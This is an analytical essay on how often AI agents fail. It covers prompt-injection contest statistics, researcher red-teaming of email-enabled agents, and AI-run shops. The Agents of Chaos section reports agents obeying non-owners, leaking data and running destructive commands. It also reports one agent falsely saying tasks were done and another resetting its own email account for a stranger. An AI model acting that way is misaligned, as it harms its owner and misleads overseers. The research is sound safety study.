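An agent that fails once in 500 attempts is much safer than one that fails once in 20, but 3,000 attempts on each would almost certainly break both. Readers therefore learn little from a report that people broke an agent unless it also gives the number of attempts.

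The attackers' skill matters as much, because p depends on the attacker as well as the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on each attempt a casual user has a one in 100,000 chance of tricking an agent and an expert has a one in ten chance. A thousand attempts by casual users would have about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one success, while ten attempts by the expert would have about a 65 percent chance.

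Skill varies a lot even among people who choose to enter such contests. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025. About 98 percent of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the last one. Another 287 people registered but did not take part, so about 15 percent of everyone who registered solved the last task.

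In real tests, the formula can also overestimate the success rate of repeated attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, which insert an attacker's instructions into text the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent and a hundred attempts 63 percent. With p at 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 percent for a hundred.

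The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If 37 percent of the targets could never be broken and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5 percent chance, the formula would give 4.7, 34 and 63 percent, almost exactly the published results. Other mixtures would fit three numbers about as well, so this doesn't prove that some targets were invulnerable. But the average success rate for single attempts can be a badly misleading guide to a hundred attempts on a particular target, because success would be almost certain on some targets and might never come on others.

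Newer models show the same pattern. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 20 percent of the time within 15 attempts. If each attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the 15-attempt rate would have been 38 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the 15-attempt rate was 2 percent. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would make the models look about equally robust, but over 15 attempts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was ten times as high.

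### Large contests with free attempts

Sending a message to Freysa was expensive, and players sent about two and a half each on average. Attempts are free in Gray Swan's contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or around 900 each.

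Their targets were 22 language models in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and the participant had to obtain another patient's records. In another, it sold insulin, and the participant had to get it to charge at least ten times the legal price. Nobody lost anything when an attack succeeded, because the records and the insulin did not exist, whereas Freysa's developers or the owner of a shop would lose something.

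Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, in about 3.4 percent of attempts. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model, and on every task. With so many attempts, this was nearly inevitable. An agent that failed only once in 20,000 attempts would still have had a 99 percent chance of failing at least once in 100,000, roughly the number that several of the models faced.

The differences between models are more informative. In the table Gray Swan (2025) published after the contest, attack success rates range from 1.47 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Participants didn't know which models they were attacking, so a model's reputation could hardly have influenced how hard they tried.

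Anyone could register, but that didn't make the participants typical of the public. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the platform, describes the testers as "essentially the whole world of red-teamers". The rewards probably attracted such people. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the $171,800 prize fund covered payments for each success and for leaderboard places, plus $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to break a model. The ten best attackers could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

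The prize fund works out at less than $3 per successful attack, and only 161 people won any cash, so many participants must have enjoyed the work or hoped to gain a reputation or a job. They resembled the staff who tried to trick the AI running Anthropic's office shop, except that they had more practice and came only to attack.

The scoring rules also affected behaviour. Participants got leaderboard credit only once for breaking a given model on a given task, so after a success it made sense to move on to targets they hadn't yet broken. This adds failed attempts on hard targets and limits the successes on easy ones, so the published rates probably depend on the scoring as well as on the models. Five people tied for first place with 924 different breaks each, out of a maximum of 968 if every model had been available for every task, so they had few targets left.

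The success rate also depends on how analysts count attempts. Gray Swan's table divides successes by chats, whereas the paper divides them by user sessions and reports an average of 12.7 percent. In the same breakdown, attacks made directly in conversation succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for indirect attacks, where the participant planted instructions in material that the agent would read. The lower rate is closer to what a shopkeeping agent would face if it only chatted with customers. The higher rate becomes relevant if the agent also reads documents or emails from strangers.

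Zou and colleagues then selected about 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per task, the attacks succeeded on between 20 and 60 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all of the tasks for most models. These rates are far higher than the contest's because the attacks had already worked at least once. They estimate how often someone with a collection of proven attacks would succeed, while the contest's average is closer to the success rate of a motivated person still searching for an attack that works. Neither figure applies to ordinary customers, who aren't trying to attack the agent.

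### Later contests with indirect attacks

Gray Swan held another large contest in late 2025 and gave attackers even more help. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants used only indirect attacks, and in nearly all scenarios they also had to keep the agent's reply from revealing that anything had gone wrong.

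About 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, almost the same share as in the spring 2025 contest. The contests had different tasks and rules, so the similar rates don't mean that models hadn't improved. Success rates varied more between models, from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants saw the agent's earlier conversation with its user and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to discover or guess both. Gray Swan had also asked the developers to switch off any filters they normally placed around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn and warn against reading the rates as the frequency of real-world attacks.

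Their upper bound applies only to attacks of that length. Each attacker in the contest could insert text only once and could not respond to what the agent did. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, by contrast, one reporter gradually overcame the agent's resistance over more than 140 messages. An attacker who has less information but can keep talking might do better than the contest results suggest.

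A few participants strongly influenced the results. In a later analysis, Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across several scenarios with only small changes. They found five groups of such attacks, four of which each came from a single participant. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If that person had not taken part in the three-week contest, several models might have looked safer.

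Comparisons between the models seem sounder than the absolute success rates. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. The organisers hid the models' names and varied which one each participant saw first. However, Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and its models did best. Hiding the names protected against bias among participants, but the scenarios could still have happened to suit one company's training.

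More realistic scenarios also had lower success rates. Attacks on coding agents, whose scenarios drew on real transcripts, succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. The rate was 4.8 percent for agents that used other software tools, where a language model sometimes simulated the results. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts may resemble the models' safety training data. If so, simulated contests overstate how often agents fail, for a reason unrelated to the participants. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether realism caused the gap.

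Gray Swan has continued to hold these contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and describes a three-week public competition to attack agents as companies deploy them. On 20 October, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge, which it called its largest prize pool. Attacking finished products should show how much protection companies add with their filters, which the earlier contest left out. This makes the agents more realistic, but the participants are still people who came to attack them.

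### Researchers as attackers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 attacking six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open model. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it by email or on Discord, a chat service.

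The participants were all volunteers, either members of the researchers' laboratory or interested collaborators. The organisers encouraged them to find ways to "break" the agents. The volunteers got agents to obey people who were not their owners, disclose sensitive information and carry out destructive commands. Sometimes an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

The study's timeline lists 16 case studies, eight labeled harmful, four community and four defensive, while the abstract gives the total as eleven. Neither number can serve as a failure rate, because the researchers chose representative cases and reported only some of the attempts that failed. Their stated goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates" but to show that serious weaknesses exist, for which a single example is enough.

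The researchers make a stronger claim about realism, describing the interactions as naturalistic and saying that the attacks were meant to match situations that public agents will inevitably face. This is plausible for the kinds of attack, since strangers will certainly impersonate owners and send misleading emails, but less convincing for the set-up as a whole. The agents had unrestricted access to their computers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice that untrusted people should not be able to message an agent directly. Some of the failures may therefore reflect this set-up more than agents in general.

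The first case shows how much an attacker can contribute to a failure. A researcher called Natalie, who didn't own the agent, asked it to keep a fictional password secret. After the agent mentioned to others that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it described as a nuclear option. She approved this twice, and the agent reset the account and lost access to its email.

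Plenty of people have sent a password to the wrong address and would sincerely beg to have it deleted. The agent's mistake, putting a stranger's request ahead of its owner's email, would be the same whether or not the request was sincere. But an ordinary correspondent might have given up when the agent said it couldn't delete the message, or backed away from the nuclear option, so we can't tell from this case how often a sincere person would push far enough to cause the mistake.

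### Prize hunters and thieves

Contests overstate how often an agent will fail in everyday use, because every participant is trying to make it fail. Estimating how many ordinary customers try to cheat an agent requires separate evidence from businesses.

An agent that holds money differs because the money itself attracts attackers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defends contests on the grounds that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to their target, so testing against a fixed list of old attacks will make defences look better than they are. People competing for a prize adapt in much the same way.

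Freysa's break-even calculation also applies to thieves. An attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the amount it could yield. Suppose an attempt costs a thief $1 in time and risk. The thief needs a 5 percent chance of success if the agent can give away $20 worth of snacks, but only a one in 50,000 chance if it can transfer $50,000. An agent that faces almost no serious attackers in the first job could therefore face many in the second.

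The stakes also determine whether the average or the worst case matters to the owner. Suppose ten of a business's 1,000 weekly conversations each include one attempt to cheat the agent, and the attempts succeed 3.4 percent of the time, as in the spring 2025 contest. If each success costs $10 in stock, the business loses an average of $3.40 a week and can ignore the problem. If one success can empty an account of $50,000, the chance that the account has been emptied is 29 percent after one week and 97 percent after ten. In that case, the owner needs to know the probability of at least one success, and a contest that finds the agent's weakest point is more useful than a survey of typical customers.

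Prize hunters are still imperfect substitutes for thieves, because a contest makes attacks easier in some respects than they would be in the real world. Contestants have permission, so they don't risk prosecution as thieves do. They also know exactly what counts as success and learn at once from an automatic judge whether they have achieved it.

Other differences make contests milder than real attacks. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest required participants to write every attack by hand and forbade them to share successful ones until 30 days after it ended. Criminals can automate their attempts, trade what works and wait until the agent's owner is asleep. Freysa charged for every message, though messaging an agent is normally free. It received only 482 messages, very few for an agent that controlled $47,000. If messages had been free, a similar agent might well have lost its money sooner, even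 if each message had been less likely to succeed.

Contests are also a poor way to choose an agent for ordinary customers. An agent that refused every request would have a perfect record against attackers but would be useless in a shop. Gray Swan partly addressed this by setting aside $10,000 of the spring 2025 prize fund for participants who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. But those requests came from people hunting for refusals, and a business needs to know how often its agent turns away customers who aren't testing it.

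## Curious visitors: the AI-run shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' vending machines had mostly served the staff of AI companies, but in April 2026 the company put AI agents in charge of a shop and a café that anyone could walk into. Many visitors came out of curiosity rather than to probe the agents.

Andon Market opened on 10 April in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco. Its manager is Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna found the painters, interviewed the staff and chose the stock, which included books, honey, playing cards and many candles.

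Andon Café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Mona, the agent in charge, ran on Google's Gemini at first. Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* reports that Mona obtained the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired the baristas, who make and serve the coffee.

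### What visitors could see

In its first weeks, the shop had empty front windows and no signs on the facade, so people walking past couldn't tell that an AI ran it. This soon became clear inside, because the goods had no price tags and customers had to pick up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad and ask Luna for prices. The founders acknowledged that they had left the tags off so that customers would have to interact with the agent.

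Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes some customers who had gone out of their way to see the experiment and others who learned about the AI as they walked in. Elliot Lee, who had come to see it, tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins, but failed at both. Luna also detected from the conversation that a reporter was in the shop, and an enthusiastic note about the visit appeared on the touchscreen. The agent's behaviour may also be atypical when a reporter is present.

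The café is less obviously run by an AI than the shop. Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, based on an AFP report, mentions a telephone for talking to Mona and a large screen in a corner that shows live transactions and describes the project. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display Mona's strangest purchases to customers. But customers can buy a coffee without using the telephone, and in Business Today's view, most people ordered, sat down and left without a second thought.

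That would make the café the better source of evidence about ordinary customers, if Business Today is right. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), however, reported that many patrons found the visit amusing. Both reports could be true of different hours of the day. The baristas could have settled the question by asking customers whether they had heard of Mona before coming in and counting the answers.

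### How curiosity changes sales

A shop's daily sales are the number of visitors multiplied by the share who buy something and by the average purchase. Curiosity brings in more visitors but tends to lower the share who buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary gift shop gets 30 visitors a day, ten of whom spend $24 each, for $240 in sales. An AI manager attracts 60 more visitors, six of whom also spend $24 each, which adds $144. But the missing price tags and the talking telephone drive away half of the ordinary buyers, which reduces sales by $120. The shop's total is then $264, close to the original $240 even though both effects were large. Once the curious visitors stop coming, sales fall to $120, half those of an ordinary shop in the same place.

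Andon Market shows signs of both effects. Some demand was for souvenirs. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna, the AI agent running the shop, reported emails, calls and online reviews asking for tungsten cubes, an old joke from Anthropic's office, which the shop priced at $225. Few people would write to a gift shop about tungsten unless they knew that story. But Luna said tea and chocolate sold in greater volume, which suggests that some customers just wanted something to eat or drink. Nobody seems to have checked Luna's statements against the shop's sales records.

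Visitors who leave without buying anything are harder to find in the reports because they produce no transaction. The shop did little to turn them into buyers. It offered free coffee, and its store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios, "We're not pushing sales."

Curiosity also brings free advertising. Andon Market's home page soon listed coverage by the New York Times, USA Today and two television outlets, and called the shop San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique. A new candle shop with a human owner would have had to pay for that kind of attention and probably wouldn't have got it. The publicity helps produce the shop's revenue, as the rented space does, but unlike the rent it doesn't appear among the costs.

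An article's value to the shop may still be modest. Suppose one sends 200 extra people to the shop and a fifth of them spend $25 each, for $1,000 in sales. Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s percent, so about $350 would be left after paying for the goods. An ordinary shop that spent more than $350 on an advertisement with the same effect would lose money on it, unless some of the new customers came back.

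Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a statement published in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, responded to a Hacker News commenter's objection that the shop proved only that people find AI interesting. It conceded that some customers came out of curiosity, and continued: "The novelty brings people in once. Quality and experience have to bring them back." It also claimed that revenue was growing, but growth is very easy to achieve in a shop's second week, especially after a recent three-day closure caused by a muddled staff schedule.

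The café's agent, Mona, treated novelty more as a way to attract customers than as a problem. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when a barista had to relay questions to Mona because the telephone on the wall wasn't working. Asked what it wanted for the café, Mona described a warm neighbourhood place where people come for the novelty of a café run largely by an AI and like it enough to return.

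### The café from April to November

The café's sales were small in the first week and much larger in the second. The news site Observer got the first-week figure from Backlund of Andon Labs, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* gives the two-week total. The latest figure is from Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (12 November 2026).

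| Period in 2026 | Reported figure | Sales per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week from 18 April | 10,000 kronor in sales | about 1,430 kronor | Observer |
| After one week | 50 to 80 customers a day | not given | Newsbeast |
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor in sales | about 3,140 kronor | PYMNTS |
| Opening to early May | over $5,700 in sales (about 54,000 kronor) | depends on the end date | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
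| 15 March to June | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 | not given | Nextgov/FCW |
| November | fewer than 10 purchases on most days | not given | Tuutti |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If 50 to 80 people came every day for a week, they spent an average of 18 to 29 kronor ($2 to $3) each, which is probably less than the price of a coffee in Stockholm. Perhaps many bought nothing, or friends paid for one another. Or the first week's total may cover fewer than seven days of trading. Over four days, the average would be 31 to 50 kronor, close to the price of one coffee.

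Subtracting the first week's sales from the two-week total leaves 34,000 kronor for the second week, more than three times as much as the first. Word of mouth and news coverage may explain the jump, but not all of the money came from people buying lunch, and a few large orders can make a small café look busy. Observer mentions someone who wanted to pay in advance for 300 coffees to give away. If Mona accepted, that order would be worth 12,000 kronor at an assumed 40 kronor per coffee, more than a third of the second week's sales. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a digest of company announcements, lists the 44,000 kronor next to business deals and events for AI agents, one of which Mona ran at a loss for the exposure.

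By early May, the café had taken about 10,000 kronor since the end of its second week, but the daily rate is unclear because the figure has no exact date. If the total runs to 5 May, the café took over 3,000 kronor a day and business was steady. If it runs to 10 May, the café took about 1,200 a day and the decline had already begun.

The café's losses are just as easy to misread. Nextgov/FCW's figure of 281,514 kronor covers the period from 15 March, about five weeks before the café opened, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution says that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. Dividing the loss by the number of trading days would therefore exaggerate how badly the café was doing day to day.

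The reported starting budget also changed. It was a little over $21,000 (roughly 200,000 kronor) in the May report, with less than $5,000 left, and 300,000 kronor in the June report. Andon Labs may have added about 100,000 kronor in between, or the two reports may have counted different things. If there was no top-up, the café used at most about 30,000 kronor of its cash between the reports, but if there was one, it could have used as much as 130,000.

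By November the early demand had clearly gone. Even at 100 kronor each, ten purchases a day would bring in 1,000 kronor, less than a third of the daily average in the first two weeks. Tuutti adds that on many days the café's revenue did not exceed its token costs, the fees for running the language model. Revenue that low would not have covered a human manager's wages either, so the café's main problem was a lack of sales rather than the price of AI.

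### The shop's thinner record

The Star reported on 25 April, 15 days after the shop opened, that it had lost about $13,000. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives the same number but says Luna had spent the money. Spending differs from a loss, because a shop that buys $5,000 worth of candles still has the candles.

Luna's estimate in Observer, from April or May, shows why the distinction matters. It put monthly operating costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, or $200 to $270 a day. Operating for 15 days would therefore cost about $7,000. Even if the shop had sold nothing, almost half of the $13,000 must have gone on something else, probably stock or fitting out.

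bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. That matches the operating costs almost exactly, since $500 a day is $15,000 a month. But it seems to leave out what the goods cost. The rent is $7,500, and one shop assistant at $22 an hour for the 56 hours a week on the shop's home page costs about $5,300 a month. Together these come to nearly $13,000, so the $14,300 has little room for stock. If the shop keeps 35 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods, it needs about $41,000 a month, or $1,350 a day, to cover its costs. That is five to seven times what it was taking.

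The shop would have lost money in its first weeks even if every visitor had been an ordinary customer and twice as many had come, so the loss is poor evidence for or against a novelty effect. The loss has more to do with the rent, which comes to $270,000 over the lease, nearly three times Luna's total budget.

One estimate of revenue also can't show a trend, and reporters' visits add little evidence of one. At $235 a day and an assumed average purchase of $25, the shop makes nine or ten sales in about eight hours. If each buyer stays for ten minutes, there is no buyer in the shop for most of the day, so a reporter who finds it empty learns very little about whether business is getting worse.

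### Fading novelty or bad management?

If novelty drew the café's first crowd, a decline would be expected, because one visit was enough to see a café run by an AI. But Mona was also a poor manager. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By June, Nextgov/FCW's visitor found most of the menu unavailable. Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns, booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in.

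Bad ordering existed from the start, while sales were still rising, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the mistakes shifted from surpluses to shortages. Surplus tomatoes waste money but don't bother customers, who may even enjoy seeing them on the shelf of shame, whereas missing buns send customers to other cafés. By then, Andon Labs had also replaced Gemini as manager with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to compare how the new model ran the business.

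The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If curious visitors stop coming, the café has less cash to buy food, and a thin menu then drives away the regulars. Wasteful buying can have the same effect by emptying the account. With 18,486 kronor left, Mona may have had good reason to order fewer buns.

The effect of the season is harder to judge. The café's outdoor tables are more useful in June than in November, but people also buy more hot drinks in cold weather. The café hasn't moved, so its location can't explain the decline by itself, though it can explain why so little business was left once the curious visitors had gone. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes the neighbourhood as residential, and a café there depends on people who come back every week. Any new café may also be busy in its first month, whoever runs it, because neighbours want to try it.

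The series therefore shows that the early demand faded. Novelty probably accounts for a good part of that, but we can't tell how much, partly because there are no sales figures between early May and November to show when the decline happened. Novelty would be the more likely cause if purchases had fallen below ten a day by the end of May, when the first rush of news was over, whereas bad management would be more likely if they had held up until the menu ran short and then collapsed.

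The café's payment records could get much closer to an answer. If novelty faded, the number of first-time customers should have dropped while the share who came back stayed about the same. If the management drove people away, a smaller share of first-time customers should have returned, particularly among those who came on days when the café had little to sell. A business can usually recognize a returning card, so the café wouldn't need to ask customers why they came. Sales at neighbouring cafés would show the effect of the season.

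News coverage provides another test because it renews public curiosity. In August the San Francisco shop was in the news again when Luna dismissed a worker. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. If the shop's sales jumped in the following week and then fell back, the size of the jump would show how much the publicity added to sales. The episode is also more evidence of weak management, unrelated to the customers.

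The most direct comparison would be a human-run shop with the same publicity, but an ordinary shop wouldn't get that much press coverage. Andon Labs would instead have to vary separately who runs the business and who the public believes is running it. A person could secretly take over Mona's job for three months while the screen, the telephone and the name stayed in place. If sales recovered, the agent's management had been the problem. The company could also open a second café in a similar street and let an agent run it without advertising that. Sales there would show how well the agent does without customers who come to see an AI-run café. The first experiment misleads customers about who is in charge, and the second hides the AI from them, so both raise ethical questions. One café in each condition would also be too few to rule out luck.

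### An experiment or an advertisement?

Andon Labs says that retail profit is not its goal. Backlund told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the company wanted to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common. In a post that Observer quotes, the founders say they want to monitor every interaction and measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have, and that they don't want a chain of AI-run shops. SFist (2026) reported in the week of the opening that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that they called Luna's forecast of a profit within three months unlikely. Johnson told Axios that the shop's backers would cover its rent and operations for three years.

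The company's explanation is consistent, and most of it was given before the losses were known, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But it fits poorly with the instruction to turn a profit and with the live display of the café's accounts, because anyone who watches the balance fall will judge the experiment by it.

Critics doubt that research is the main purpose. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admitted that his own coverage served the company's interests. The New York Times said that some might call the shop a stunt. The Sources reporter, who visited partly to find out whether it was a stunt or a working shop, concluded that it was somewhere in between.

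The shop can be both an experiment and an advertisement, because Andon Labs sells tests of AI agents. By Luna's figures and at a 35 percent margin, the shop loses about $12,000 a month, which may be a reasonable price for coverage in the national press. But if the company is partly paying for that coverage, it has less reason than an ordinary owner to stop the losses. The dismissal of a worker and the candles each brought the shop more attention than a month of ordering tea correctly would have.

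## How ordinary customers treat an AI they did not come to test

Some people must have gone to the Stockholm café just for coffee, but nobody counted them. Better evidence on ordinary customers comes from companies that used an AI in their normal business and randomly chose who would deal with it. The people in these experiments wanted a job, a loan or a load for their truck, and had no particular reason to care how well the AI did.

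### Job applicants interviewed by an AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to three groups. An AI voice agent was to interview 40,103 of the applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI, and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants had a good deal at stake, since the jobs paid $280 to $435 a month in a country where the minimum wage was between $125 and $260.

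Applicants who got an AI interviewer did slightly better. Of these, 9.73 percent received a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those who got a human interviewer, and 5.42 percent were still in the job after a month, compared with 4.62 percent. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired through AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study, though the company had no role in the analysis.

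When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that they expected it to be fairer and more standardised, and that it was more convenient because it was always available. The procedure may also have raised the figure, because the AI phoned applicants who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Someone already talking to the AI may have found it easiest to continue.

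Applicants who disliked the AI mostly seem to have quit or disengaged. Five percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. In another 12 percent, the applicant was distracted or barely responded, compared with 7 percent of the interviews by humans. In Anthropic's office, by contrast, people who found the AI odd stayed to play with it.

But the applicants had little to gain from manipulating the interviewer. The AI couldn't hire anyone, and a human would read anything an applicant talked it into saying. Applicants could still have cheated by reading prepared answers aloud, which Jabarian and Henkel mention as a risk for such systems. They would have done this to get past the AI and get a job, and an employer would face the same behavior in ordinary hiring.

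### Telling people that the caller is an AI

An earlier experiment found a much stronger reaction to a similar announcement. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, made by either human workers or a chatbot that followed a tight script. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a later study of AI sales agents, says the calls offered loan renewals. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Luo and colleagues found that purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent when the chatbot identified itself before the conversation. These figures imply that it then sold about a fifth as much as proficient workers and roughly as much as inexperienced ones.

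Customers who knew the caller was a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The announcement had a smaller effect when it came late in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same announcement would probably reduce sales by less today.

The closest newer test fits that expectation but doesn't prove it. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. The drivers' response rate fell by about 11 percent when the chatbot that phoned them disclosed that it was a chatbot. Responding to a dispatcher is a much smaller step than buying a loan, so this doesn't replicate the loan experiment. A driver who ignores the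 chatbot may also miss paid work, whereas a customer who ends a sales call loses little. The drop may have been 11 percent rather than 80 because of the different task, China's growing familiarity with AI, or both.

The announcements in these studies told people only that the caller was an AI. Jabarian and Henkel call theirs a natural field experiment, meaning that the applicants knew about the AI but not about the experiment. People who learn that a caller is an AI may reconsider what it can do for them. If they also learn that the interaction is an experiment, they may reconsider why they are there, whether a loss would hurt anyone, and who would enjoy hearing about it afterwards. Anthropic's employees knew that the office shop was run by an AI and that it was an experiment, so their behaviour can't show which fact mattered more.

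The distinction also affects what counts as bias. Many businesses will announce their AI in ordinary use, as PSG did under its compliance rules. If customers react to the announcement the same way in the experiment and in ordinary use, their reaction affects both averages in the bias formula and cancels out. An experiment with a disclosed AI would then be biased only by what people know about the experiment. But if the company plans to hide the AI later, the announcement adds to the bias, and the loan study suggests the experiment could badly underestimate sales.

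When customers want something from the AI, disclosure may matter less than the AI's usefulness. In one of the retail experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, 44,614 consumers got either an AI agent or an automatic reply saying that no customer service was available. *Selling in the Wild* reports that the agent increased sales by 16.3 percent and that return rates and ratings did not get worse. Steady return rates suggest that the agent didn't talk many people into things they didn't want. They reveal little about attempts to manipulate the agent. Prices were the same in both groups, so a customer who pressed it for a bargain presumably didn't get one.

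### Taking advantage of an AI when it pays

Laboratory experiments suggest that ordinary people exploit AI agents even when nobody has invited them to do it for fun. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had participants in the United States play short games for money against either another person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

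In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. A point was worth two cents, so betraying the first player earned an extra 60 cents. Seventy-five percent of second players rewarded a human's trust, but only 34 percent rewarded an AI's. Beforehand, they had been about as likely to expect cooperation from the AI (83 percent) as from a human (79 percent).

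*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player) | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
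| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and a player who expects the other to cooperate earns more by being selfish. In Stag Hunt, a player who is selfish toward a cooperative partner earns less than by cooperating, but still more than the partner. If participants had mainly wanted to beat the AI, they should have been selfish in Stag Hunt more often against it than against a human. The difference was small and not statistically significant, so they seem to have wanted the money. Many probers, by contrast, will spend hours breaking an agent for no gain.

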